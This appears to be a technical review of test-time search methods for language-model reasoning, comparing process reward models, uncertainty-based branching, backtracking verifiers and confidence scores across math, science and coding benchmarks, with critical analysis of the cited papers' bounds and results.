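In one MATH example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two candidate steps. The Math-Shepherd PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. The variance across dropout passes was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, or standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.03. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would put the correct step first, at 0.73 against 0.67. Subtracting half a standard deviation would leave the wrong step narrowly ahead. Adding a bonus for uncertainty, as search algorithms often do to encourage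 exploration, would widen the wrong step's lead.

Song and colleagues' method, Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search, works as follows in its simpler form:

1. Score each candidate seven times with dropout on, and compute the mean and the spread.
2. Classify candidates with a large spread as uncertain.
3. Add a bonus to the mean of each uncertain candidate. If the total comes within 0.04 of the best reliable candidate's mean, or exceeds it, score the candidate more times.
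4. Divide the next samples among all candidates in proportion to exp(mean/0.2).

The last stage limits the damage from an error even if the extra scoring doesn't correct it. If the wrong step has a mean score of 0.85 and the correct one 0.76, the wrong step gets 61% of the samples and the correct one gets 39%, whereas greedy selection would drop the correct step. An adaptive version sets the thresholds and budgets at each step with a small controller trained by reinforcement learning on MATH problems with known answers.

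Two propositions are meant to justify the approach. The first concerns a search that trusts a single score. At each of T steps, there is a probability ε that the candidates include an out-of-distribution one. In that case the search chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The expected final accuracy is then at most

R*(h₀) − TεΔρ,

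where R*(h₀) is the chance of success at the start. With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.25 and Δ = 0.1, the loss over 20 steps is at least 10 percentage points. This is mostly a restatement of the assumptions, since the proof adds up equal losses. They can't stay equal for ever, because after 200 steps the total loss would reach 100 points.

In the second proposition, the search draws K_t versions of the PRM at step t, averages their scores, and adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / K_t). Accuracy is then at least

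R*(h₀) − 2ε Σ √(2 ln t / K_t) − O(1),

where the sum runs over the steps from t = 2 and O(1) stands for a constant. If K_t grows in proportion to t, the loss grows no faster than ε√(T ln T), which is slower than T.

The proof leaves out the hardest part of the problem by assuming that the PRM's scores are unbiased, so that averaging over enough versions gives the true value. If most versions of the PRM overrate the same kind of mistake, as Math-Shepherd's PRM may have done in the example, more passes only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

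Despite its name, the bonus in the proposition also can't favor uncertain candidates, because it depends only on t and K_t, which are the same for every candidate at a given step. At step 5 with seven passes, the bonus is 0.68, so averages of 0.85 and 0.76 become 1.53 and 1.44. Ranking by the plain average would select the same step, and the proof works equally well without the bonus. The proposition is therefore about the benefit of averaging unbiased scores, not about exploring uncertain candidates. In the actual method, the bonus does affect which uncertain candidates get more passes, because stage 3 compares them with reliable candidates that have no bonus.

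The bound is also too loose to be informative for solutions of ordinary length. With ε = 0.2, K_t = t and 20 steps, the sum term alone allows a loss of 5.2, although a probability can't fall by more than 1.

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the propositions are. On the 500 MATH problems, averaged over all policies, PRMs and budgets, the simpler version scored 70.6%, compared with 68.8% for DORA, the best competing method, which spreads samples over distinct lines of reasoning. The adaptive version's published average is 73.7%, but the 15 results behind it average 72.4%. On AIME 2024, DORA scored 13.6%, the simpler version 15.9% and the adaptive version 17.4%. The extra scoring was included in the budgets, where 18 dropout passes were counted as equal to generating one step.

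Song and colleagues also replaced the dropout passes with a single ordinary score. For Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, this lowered the simpler version's accuracy on MATH from 87.7% to 85.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B with the Math-Shepherd PRM, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.7%. Repeated scoring helped more with the weaker PRM. But the change removed both the averaging and the uncertainty estimate, so part of the benefit may come from averaging several noisy scores.

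### What a reliable verifier makes possible

With a good enough scorer, guided search can solve problems that repeated sampling could never solve in practice. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an idealised process verifier, which determines whether a text has some continuation that satisfies a given rule. A value model has a harder task because it also has to estimate how likely the policy is to write such a continuation.

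In the simplest example, a policy writes D binary digits at random, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Repeated sampling needs 2^D attempts on average, or D · 2^D calls to the policy. A search that checks each digit and redraws it after a rejection averages two calls per digit, or 2D in total. For D = 20, repeated sampling needs about 21 million calls, while the digit-by-digit search needs 40.

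Search can keep this advantage even with an imperfect verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong digits but never rejects a correct one. The chance of getting all 20 digits right is then (1/1.05)²⁰, or 38%, close to the survival rate in the pruning example. If a final check is available and the search restarts after each failure, it still needs fewer than 1,000 calls on average. A 5% error rate at each step barely matters when repeated sampling succeeds once in a million attempts, though it would be very harmful if repeated sampling succeeded 10% of the time.

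Botta and colleagues also construct tasks that no algorithm can solve efficiently without a process verifier. In one, the policy writes a string of binary digits, each with a given weight, and the weights of the digits that are 1 must add up to a target. Checking a finished string is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The verifier doesn't remove this difficulty, because determining whether a partial string can still reach the target is a problem of the same kind. The theorem shows how much a good verifier can help, but not that training can produce one.

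The experiments used small trained verifiers and let the policy backtrack. When the verifier rejects the text, the program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the policy's most likely choices and continues. One experiment tested a small Transformer that completes sequences of brackets, using partial sequences on which it tended to fail. Ordinary sampling completed 33% of these correctly. Allowing up to four backtracks of six tokens each raised accuracy to 92%. The verifier was a single linear layer, trained on 792 examples, that read the policy's hidden state.

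The gain was smaller on a more realistic task, in which CodeLlama 7B wrote test cases for a Python function. With backtracking, 71.4% of the 800 requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% without it. Choosing the better of two candidates for each line gave 68.4%, but choosing the best of eight gave only 55.9%. With a perfect verifier, backtracking still reached only 71.9%, so the policy was then the main limit. Erasing ten tokens at a time instead of four lowered accuracy to 62.2%, probably because the policy had to rewrite more text and made new mistakes.

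### Backtracking with imperfect scores

Botta and colleagues set the number and length of backtracks by hand. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, derive a rule for going back from the scores themselves. Their starting point is a search that draws its next step at random, with probability proportional to

π(a | s) · V(s followed by a),

where π is the policy's probability for the step. With exact values, every finished solution is correct, and each correct solution appears in the proportion in which the policy would write it.

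Small errors in a value model's scores can build up over a long text. In one example, a policy writes random strings of a, b and c, and any string without a c is correct. If the value model overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%, the search writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance between the resulting distribution of strings and the intended one is then about 9% for strings of 25 letters and 37% for strings of 400. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of strings. The search still never writes a c, so every string is correct, but the strings are less varied.

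A second example is more directly relevant to finding correct answers. Suppose a mistake lowers the value model's score only after the following step. All the candidates from one point then get the same score, so choosing among them is no better than chance. The mistake shows up in the next round's scores, but only a search that can backtrack can use that information.

Their algorithm, VGB, adds the option of deleting the latest step at each point. The weight of each next step a is π(a | s) multiplied by its estimated value, and the weight of going back is the estimated value of the current partial solution s. For example, a partial solution scored at 0.6 might have two equally likely next steps, scored at 0.9 and 0.3. The weights are then 0.45, 0.15 and 0.60, so the search goes back half the time. If both next steps score only 0.1, their weights total 0.10 and the search goes back 86% of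 the time. A sharp fall in value after a step therefore makes the search likely to go back and try something else.

With exact values, the weights of the next steps add up to the value of the current point, so the search goes back as often as it goes forward, which makes it slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of moves grows as H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the number of steps in a solution and every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. The search may also stop before completing a solution and have to restart, which adds another factor of H, although a modified version avoids this.

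If an exact check of final answers is available, the distribution of VGB's finished solutions can be made as close to the intended one as desired, however long the solutions are. But the condition on the scores is strict. If the value model gives 0.06 to a partial solution whose true value is 0.6, then 1 + ε is at least 10 and the bound on the number of moves increases by a factor of 10,000. If it gives 0 to a partial solution that can still succeed, the guarantee no longer applies. A second theorem requires only that the errors be small on average over the intended solutions, but it allows up to H⁵ moves and gives a weaker guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a limit on the absolute error is not enough for any efficient algorithm. An error of 0.01, for example, is ten times the true value of a partial solution that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

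So far, the experiments cover only small tasks. With a language model trained on bracket sequences, VGB gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than picking the best block at each stage, with a similar number of policy calls. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the intended range of lengths more closely than the version without backtracking, with nearly equal shares of distinct outputs (37.4% and 37.0%). The benefits mostly required extra computation, and none of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning.

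Beam search can fail even with perfect values when answers earn partial credit, because value measures how well the unguided policy would do from a given point, and a search with good scores may do much better. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a policy writes random binary digits. With 20 digits, a string that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 1/1,024. Greedy selection starts with 1 because the average reward is twice as high, and strings that start with 1 soon fill a moderately wide beam too. But a search that started with 0 could use the later scores to find the full reward.

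### Matching the search to the scorer and the policy

In the table below, a score is reliable if it usually ranks partial solutions to the same problem correctly. The recommendations are inferences from the results above, and no single experiment compared all four cases.

| Case | Strategy | Reason | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable score, unsure policy | Beam search or DVTS with several candidates per step, then a weighted vote | The candidates differ in value and the score can find the better ones | On easy problems or with large budgets, small scoring errors can outweigh the benefit |
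| Reliable score, confidently wrong policy | Many different opening steps, separate beams, and backtracking over several steps | Continuations from one point are nearly identical, so the score has little to choose from, and majority voting favours the wrong answer | If the policy never writes a valid step, only a better policy will help |
| Unreliable score, policy often right | Repeated sampling with an exact checker, or a majority vote if there is none | Early selection may discard every valid path, while independent samples preserve them | A vote fails on problems where the policy favours a wrong answer |
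| Both unreliable | Repeated sampling if an exact checker exists, otherwise a stronger policy or a better scorer | Neither the votes nor the scores can identify a correct answer | Even with a checker, the policy must sometimes produce a correct solution |

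## Using uncertainty to choose where to branch and value to choose what to keep

Ordinary beam search samples equally from every partial solution, so many of the candidates it scores are nearly identical. Several methods avoid this by using the policy's uncertainty to choose where to sample alternatives and a value score to choose which partial solutions to keep.

### Branching at the first uncertain token

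Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, add an entropy threshold τ to PRM-guided beam search. Their search keeps K partial solutions, and each round works as follows:

1. The policy writes a next step for each partial solution, while the program computes the token entropy at every position.
2. If the entropy never exceeds τ, that step is the partial solution's only candidate.
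3. If it does, the program goes back to the first token above τ, deletes the text from there on, and samples W continuations.
4. The program removes exact duplicates, scores the remaining candidates with a PRM and keeps the best K.

If |U| partial solutions contain an uncertain token, the round produces at most K + (W − 1)|U| candidates. With K = 4, W = 4 and one uncertain partial solution, that makes 4 + 3 = 7 candidates, where ordinary beam search would produce 16. The counts are equal only when all four partial solutions are uncertain.

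The false line from the earlier fraction problem, 5x = 6x − 7, shows why the two signals suit different jobs. The policy gave the wrong "7" a probability of 0.60 and the correct "14" a probability of 0.40, an entropy of 0.97 bits. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, the search would keep "5x = 6x −" and sample the rest four times, with an 87% chance of getting "14" at least once. Ranking by log-probability would still favour the false line, but a PRM that detects the mistake would pick the correct one. If the policy had given "7" a probability of 0.99, the entropy would be only 0.08 bits and the search would sample no alternative.

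Li and colleagues examined 50 entropy spikes and found that 39 led to a flawed step, which suggests that spikes are good places to branch. But the threshold's usefulness also depends on how many flawed steps have no spike, because the search generates no alternatives to those steps.

Some entropy spikes have little to do with reasoning. *TreeAdv* (2026), which uses branching to train models, has a list of tokens, such as spaces, brackets and formatting symbols, where it never branches because the alternatives rarely differ in meaning. Spikes can also cluster. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), another training method, the four highest-entropy tokens of a solution often fell within one short stretch. Choosing branch points by the entropy of whole sentences spread them out better.

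### What the entropy threshold gains

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and three Llama 3 models, all with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both searches used K = 4, W = 4 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The CFA questions come from mock exams for financial analysts, and the AIME set has 90 problems from 2022 to 2024.

| Benchmark | Majority vote, 16 solutions | PRM beam search | Entropy-Gated Branching |
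|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| MATH-500 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| AIME | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| CFA Level I | 57.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| CFA Level II | 47.4 | 45.7 | 50.3 |

Entropy-Gated Branching beat beam search in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and lost in eight. Three of the losses were with the smallest Llama model. The average gain was 1.3 points overall but only 0.7 on the three mathematics benchmarks. Part of the large gain on CFA Level II is uncertain, because the paper lists Qwen3-4B's beam search accuracy there as 52.3% in one table and 58.3% in another.

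The clearer benefit of Entropy-Gated Branching is its speed. It ran 31% to 75% faster than beam search on the mathematics benchmarks and 33% to 40% faster on the financial ones.

The PRM was trained on mathematics and may score finance reasoning poorly, which could explain the gain on CFA Level II. Beam search with this PRM did worse there than a majority vote. When the scorer is weak, sampling fewer alternatives leaves fewer chances to select a bad one. When Li and colleagues switched to a PRM that gave lower beam search accuracy, the threshold's effect on Llama-3.2-1B improved from −0.5 to +1.7 points across four benchmarks. For Qwen3-1.7B it barely changed, from +2.6 to +2.8.

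The threshold needs tuning because a bad choice can lower accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 82.4% when the search branched at every step, 69.0% with a threshold of 0.5 bits, 84.9% with 3 bits, and 78.4% with no branching. Li and colleagues advise tuning the threshold for each domain, although they describe it in their appendix as mostly a property of the model family. The results for Llama-3.2-1B support the advice. On MATH-500, every threshold from 0.5 to 4 bits did worse than both branching at every step and never branching, while on CFA Level II a threshold of 4 bits did best. The beam search scores in this tuning experiment are identical to those in the main results, so both may use the same questions, which would inflate the method's results.

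Keeping more partial solutions helped more than sampling more alternatives at each uncertain point. Increasing the number of partial solutions kept (K) from 2 to 16 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 36.2% to 48.8%, but the same increase in the number of alternatives sampled (W) added only one or two points.

Long reasoning changes the trade-off between accuracy and time. On CFA Level II, Qwen3-8B scored 61.4% with Entropy-Gated Branching and thinking mode off, but 68.8% with thinking mode on and no search. Using both gave 73.0% and raised the average running time from about 60 to 280 seconds. Ordinary beam search with thinking mode on scored 70.4%.

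### Measuring how much the sampled steps differ

Token entropy can be high because the policy has several ways to word the same step. Uncertainty-Aware Allocation, by Huang and colleagues, instead compares the sampled steps. It must sample them first, so it saves computation only in later rounds.

Beyond the GSM8K test with Llama-3.1-8B, they also found widespread near-duplicate branches with Qwen3-32B, in MCTS, and on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require several steps of reasoning. High similarity between texts doesn't prove that one of them is redundant, because a single wrong digit hardly changes an embedding. The final answers are better evidence of redundancy. The more similar the continuations from one point were, the fewer distinct answers they reached, with an average rank correlation of about −0.5. Similar next steps also tended to have similar continuations,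 so the search can set a budget before generating the continuations.

For B sampled next steps, the uncertainty is the average of

1 − cos(e_i, e_j)

over all pairs, where e_i is the policy's hidden state at the last token of step i. Identical steps give 0. In beam search, the program rescales these averages so that they run from 0 to 1 across the partial solutions in a round. Where the result is below 0.5, two rules apply:

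- Pruning keeps only the two next steps with the highest value, instead of all four.
- Budgeting samples two continuations from each of those steps, instead of four.

Together, the rules reduce 16 possible continuations (4 × 4) to 4 (2 × 2). Above the threshold, the search keeps all four steps and the full budget. Because of the rescaling, the partial solution with the least varied steps always gets a reduced budget, even in a round where all the steps are varied, and the one with the most varied steps always keeps its full budget, even if those steps are nearly identical.

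### The sample-size bound and its blind spot

Huang and colleagues support the method with a bound on the number of samples n that a search needs to estimate the average of some quantity over the possible next steps. They mainly consider the entropy of the final answer, but the bound also covers the chance of a correct answer. For a quantity between 0 and R, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if

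n ≥ (2 min{L²U, R²/4} / ε² + 2R / (3ε)) · ln(2/δ).

Here U measures how widely the embeddings of the possible next steps vary. L comes from a smoothness assumption, which is that the quantity differs by at most Ld between two steps whose embeddings are a distance d apart. Fewer samples are therefore enough when the embeddings vary less.

R = 1 when the value is the chance of a correct answer. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 48 samples when the steps vary widely and 10 when they are identical. But one sample would be enough for identical steps, and the method uses budgets of four and two. The bound therefore supports taking more samples when the steps vary more, but it doesn't justify those specific budgets.

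The smoothness assumption is weakest when a small change in a step's text can make the step wrong. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write 5x = 6x − 7, with a value of 0.1, or 5x = 6x − 14, with a value of 0.9, and the two lines have a cosine similarity of 0.99. U is then only 0.005, but L must be at least 5.7 and the bound is still 34 samples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't justify smaller budgets for steps that differ by one digit or sign. If the search has already sampled both lines, it can still use an accurate value score to keep the correct one.

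A value score can't identify a correct step if every sampled step contains the same mistake. If the policy writes 5x = 6x − 7 all four times, the variation is zero and the search halves its budget where a different step is most needed. An accurate PRM may give all four a low score, so the search drops them for another partial solution, but the score doesn't change how many alternatives the search samples at this point. Huang and colleagues note that their measure reflects the model's uncertainty, not correctness, and that they have no bound on the chance of pruning a correct branch.

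### How much computation the method saves

The table gives results on MATH-500 when a PRM supplied the value score. Tokens are thousands per problem.

| Policy and search | Accuracy, full budget | Accuracy, reduced budget | Tokens, full budget | Tokens, reduced budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | 59.3% | 58.0% | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCTS | 63.0% | 65.0% | 17.6 | 10.9 |
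| Qwen3-32B, beam search | 86.3% | 86.0% | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | 84.0% | 84.0% | 27.8 | 18.1 |

Across GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, the method cut token use by 10% to 42% in beam search and by 31% to 90% in MCTS. Average accuracy hardly changed, although with Llama-3.1-8B the method never improved beam search's accuracy and lowered it by up to 2.2 points. The 90% reduction came from MCTS with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, with the policy's confidence as the value score. Tokens per problem fell from 134,000 to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. The original MCTS was unusually wasteful, however. Ordinary beam search with the same model and score reached 86.7% with 10,000 tokens.

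Pruning and budgeting overlap more than the reduction from 16 continuations to 4 suggests. In PRM-guided beam search on GSM8K, pruning alone cut tokens per problem from 2,840 to 2,360, and budgeting alone cut them to 2,220. Using both cut them only to 2,210, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.0%.

The method can also work without access to hidden states. For GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much the PRM's scores varied among the sampled steps, so the external model supplied both the uncertainty and the value signals. This saved 25% to 48% of tokens on the three benchmarks, with accuracy within one point of the full search.

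### DeepLook: looking ahead instead of using a value model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLook*, use the policy's confidence for both jobs. They measure it over different stretches of text: a drop in confidence triggers branching, and the confidence of what follows each branch determines which one to continue. In the main experiments, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes one main solution in segments of 512 tokens. The program averages the token confidence over each segment, with the same formula as DeepConf.
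2. When a segment's confidence falls to the 10th percentile of the last eight segments, itself included, the program discards it and samples 64 replacements.
3. The policy extends each replacement by another 512 tokens. The average confidence over this extension is the replacement's score.
4. The main solution continues from the highest-scoring replacement, provided that its score is high enough. The policy also completes 10% to 25% of the replacements, without branching again.
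5. After at most two rounds of branching, the finished solutions hold a majority vote.

Even if confidence only fluctuated at random, the trigger would fire about once every eight segments, because any group of eight has a least confident member. This makes the evidence for the trigger harder to interpret. In wrong solutions by Qwen3-32B, Yang and colleagues counted 11.6 uncertain segments on average, compared with 5.7 in correct ones, and the first came 24% of the way through instead of 41%. Both differences could arise simply because wrong solutions are longer. A longer solution has more chances for confidence to dip, and the first dip comes at a smaller fraction of its length.

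The evidence for the lookahead is stronger. With DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2025, extending it from one 32-token segment to 16 raised accuracy from 73.3% to 83.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. This may be because a false step can look fluent at first but lower the model's confidence in the text that follows. However, the search has to generate 64 × 1,024 tokens, or about 66,000, in each round before it chooses a branch. A PRM could score the replacements without the extensions, but this would require processing their text with a second network.

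Yang and colleagues compared DeepLook with the aggressive online setting of DeepConf, using four open-weight models and four mathematics competitions. DeepLook used 87.3% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy was equal or higher in 12 of the 16 model-competition pairs. Each competition had 30 problems, and in 14 of the pairs the two methods differed by one problem or less. A sign test on the wins and losses gave p = 0.118, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable.

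The results were worse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With DeepSeek-8B, DeepLook scored 64.6% and DeepConf scored 71.7%. With Qwen3-32B, DeepLook scored 72.7% and DeepConf scored 73.0%. In the cases that Yang and colleagues examined, the model hallucinated a fact and then reasoned from it consistently, so the false branch got a high lookahead score. Looking further ahead can correct such a mistake only if the mistake eventually makes the policy less confident. A value model might detect it, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

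### Removing the ranking and measuring the loss

The experiments with Entropy-Gated Branching and Uncertainty-Aware Allocation swap one value score for another but never replace the score with a random choice, so they don't show how much of the accuracy depends on ranking. Changing the PRM in Entropy-Gated Branching lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but this comparison measures only the difference between two trained scorers.

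Branching alone doesn't raise the average value of the candidates, even at an uncertain point, so any improvement has to come from ranking the branches or voting among them.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepLook without its ranking step, which used confidence rather than value. On HMMT 2025, DeepSeek-8B scored 69.3% with the full method, 64.0% with branching and voting but no ranking, and 61.9% with ranking but no vote. The test has 30 problems, so the 5.3-point loss from removing the ranking is less than two problems. Continuing from a random branch improved on greedy decoding by only 0.1 points with DeepSeek-8B, as expected, but by 4.9 points with Qwen3-32B.

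*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment. It replaced the external judges in a multi-stage search with random selection, and result quality fell substantially, with a larger drop when the search discarded more candidates. However, the task was to write insights about data from charts, and the search didn't use uncertainty to choose where to branch.

### Does it matter where the search branches?

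Any branching produces more candidates, so a method for choosing branching points also needs to be compared with random branching. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Tree*, branched at high-entropy tokens that also received enough attention from the model to seem important, and used no ranking model. With 20 finished solutions per problem, coverage was higher than with 20 independent samples in 15 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, equal in four and lower in two. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, coverage was 83.4%, compared with 80.6% for independent sampling. Branching equally often at random positions did significantly worse. This supports using entropy to find alternatives, but coverage doesn't show whether a search could pick the correct one.

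*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim et al., 2026) found no advantage in branching at uncertain tokens. The method writes the first 2,048 tokens of a solution, chooses one token as the fork, samples 32 continuations from there and takes a majority vote. It used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than 32 complete solutions, mostly with similar accuracy. With DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, accuracy was 86.0% whether the fork was the token with the lowest or the highest confidence score.

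Their formula also appears to do the opposite of what they intended. It averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and forks where the average is lowest, which they describe as the least confident point. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other nine share the rest equally, the average is −6.1, while for ten equally likely tokens it is −2.3. The lowest average therefore marks a point where the policy is nearly certain. The method probably saves tokens because it writes the shared opening only once, wherever it forks.

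### Using a value score to decide when to branch

Uncertainty misses mistakes that the policy makes confidently, but a value score can sometimes detect them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a trained external model to choose both where to branch and what to keep. The policy is a coding agent, and each step is an action such as editing a file or running a test. The external model, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, scores each proposed action. If the score is low, the program samples alternatives and the verifier ranks them.

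With this method, MiniMax-M2.7 resolved 77.2% of the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, up from 75.5%. The program sampled alternatives at only 3.4% of steps, and the total cost rose by 9%, not counting the verifier's computation. Using an untrained model of the same size to compare three candidates at every step resolved 76.4% of the issues but cost 2.26 times as much as using no verifier.

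Zou and colleagues also tested, on 202 of the issues, the effects of changing which model decided where to sample alternatives and which model ranked them. When a trained verifier decided where to sample and MiniMax-M2.7 itself ranked the alternatives, the search resolved 73.3% of the issues. It resolved 71.1% when an untrained verifier decided where to sample, and 72.0% when the trained verifier also did the ranking. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they only suggest that a small model can decide when to branch while a stronger one ranks the alternatives.

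More frequent checking made the results worse. One version of the trained verifier resolved 72.3% of the 202 issues when the program sampled alternatives at 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it did so at every step. Without a verifier, the agent resolved 68.5%. Zou and colleagues suggest this may be because they had removed near-identical actions from the verifier's training data. During a search, all the alternatives come from the same policy and may differ only slightly, so the verifier has to make distinctions it rarely saw in training.

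## Direct comparisons of internal confidence and external scores

Measuring what a trained scorer adds to a search requires holding the policy and search algorithm fixed and changing only the score. Smirnov and colleagues did this with their ThinkBooster library, pairing several search methods with a PRM, a probe and four untrained scores computed from token probabilities. They also estimated each pairing's computation, counting 2 × parameters × tokens for every model involved.

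### Mathematics with short solutions

The policy in their main mathematics test was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which writes fairly short solutions without a separate thinking phase. The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Voting and best-of-N used eight solutions, and beam search kept five partial solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Gaokao 2023 contains Chinese university entrance questions in English. The last column gives the computation used on MATH-500 as a multiple of the computation needed to write one solution per problem.

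| Method and score | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Gaokao 2023 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 83.2 | 39.3 | 68.6 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 86.4 | 44.7 | 72.4 | 7 |
| Best-of-8, perplexity | 86.0 | 42.6 | 72.7 | 7 |
| Best-of-8, PRM | 87.4 | 45.9 | 74.4 | 16 |
| Beam search, perplexity | 84.6 | 42.2 | 70.4 | 62 |
| Beam search, ReProbe | 85.0 | 41.8 | 72.2 | 60 |
| Beam search, PRM | 87.2 | 47.6 | 75.6 | 272 |

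The PRM beat every untrained score on all three benchmarks, leading the best of them by 1.4 to 3.3 points in best-of-8 and by 1.9 to 4.4 points in beam search. Beam search was worth running only with the PRM, because with any of the untrained scores it did worse than a majority vote on every benchmark while using roughly ten times as much computation.

The probe also did worse than the majority vote, and about as well as the untrained scores. This is a weaker result than in Ni and colleagues' own tests, where ReProbe guided beam search at least as well as this PRM. Those tests used a different policy, Qwen3-8B, and different rules for combining step scores.

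The PRM was more accurate than voting but took more computation. Best-of-8 with the PRM improved on the vote by one to two points and took a little over twice the computation. Beam search with the PRM improved on it by 0.8 to 3.2 points and took 39 to 57 times the computation. The same computation as beam search would have allowed a vote over more than 300 solutions per problem, which Smirnov and colleagues didn't test. These computation totals are theoretical and count the PRM's full input at every scoring call, including text it already processed at an earlier step. A server that stores earlier results would need less computation.

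These conditions suit the PRM because it comes from the same model family as the policy, the problems resemble its training data, and the solutions have clear steps. For each method, Smirnov and colleagues also tried many settings to choose the rule for combining step scores. If they used the test questions to choose, all the scored methods would look slightly better relative to a plain vote than they are.

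### Long reasoning and code

The PRM's advantage mostly disappeared when the policy was Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The next table includes MUR, a method that samples alternatives only at uncertain steps, and HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with extensive tests.

| Method and score | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 75.6 | 64.4 | 79.3 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 82.2 | 73.3 | – |
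| Best-of-8, entropy | 74.4 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
| Best-of-8, PRM | 81.1 | 74.4 | 80.9 |
| Beam search, entropy | 75.6 | 62.2 | 84.1 |
| Beam search, PRM | 71.1 | 66.7 | 84.8 |
| MUR, entropy | 74.4 | 65.6 | 88.8 |
| MUR, PRM | 77.8 | 67.8 | 82.1 |

On AIME 2024, beam search with the PRM scored below a single solution and 11 points below a majority vote, while using 62 times the vote's computation. It trailed the single solution by only four answers out of 90 (30 problems, three runs), which may be chance, but it trailed the vote by ten. The same PRM did better at choosing among finished solutions, where it roughly matched the vote. It therefore seems to score unfinished reasoning poorly, as in the Value-Guided Search experiments, where it also added little to a vote. Smirnov and colleagues had to identify steps in the thinking text by looking for phrases that signal a conclusion, a check or a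 correction, and they describe reliable step boundaries as an open problem for reasoning models.

On code, the result depends on the search method. With MUR, all four untrained scores beat the PRM, and entropy beat it by 6.7 points, or 11 problems. The PRM was in the middle of the range with best-of-8 and slightly ahead of the other four scores with beam search. Smirnov and colleagues suggest that the PRM does poorly on code because its training data were mostly mathematical, whereas token probabilities aren't tied to a subject. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the PRM did best in beam search on the same problems. MUR's accuracy with the PRM also had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over three runs, compared with 0.9 with entropy, and its computation with the PRM varied by more than half of the average.

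These tests can't show how well a PRM trained on code would do. Smirnov and colleagues used the mathematical PRM because they found no released one for coding.

A PRM can sometimes still help outside its intended subject. Smirnov and colleagues also applied the PRM to GPT-OSS-120B, a policy 17 times its size. Beam search raised accuracy from 83.5% to 87.8% on HumanEval+ and from 70.3% to 73.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Best-of-N raised the share of correct GPU programs from 26% to 30% on 100 tasks. These runs included no comparison with an untrained score, so token probabilities alone might have produced part of the gain.

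### A stronger policy

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of score to test their budgeting method. The rows without that method compare the scores directly for policy models of two different strengths. Confidence was again the average log-probability of the tokens, and the PRM was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All searches ended with a majority vote. Accuracy is in percent, and token counts are in thousands per MATH-500 problem.

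| Policy and search | MATH-500, confidence | MATH-500, PRM | Tokens, confidence | Tokens, PRM | AIME 2024, confidence | AIME 2024, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | 57.0 | 59.3 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCTS | 61.4 | 63.0 | 21.7 | 17.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search | 86.7 | 86.3 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | 88.0 | 84.0 | 134.5 | 27.8 | 26.7 | 16.0 |

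With the weaker policy, the PRM outperformed confidence in all four comparisons, and it led by about two points on GSM8K as well. With the stronger policy, the two scores performed equally well in beam search, and confidence did better in MCTS.

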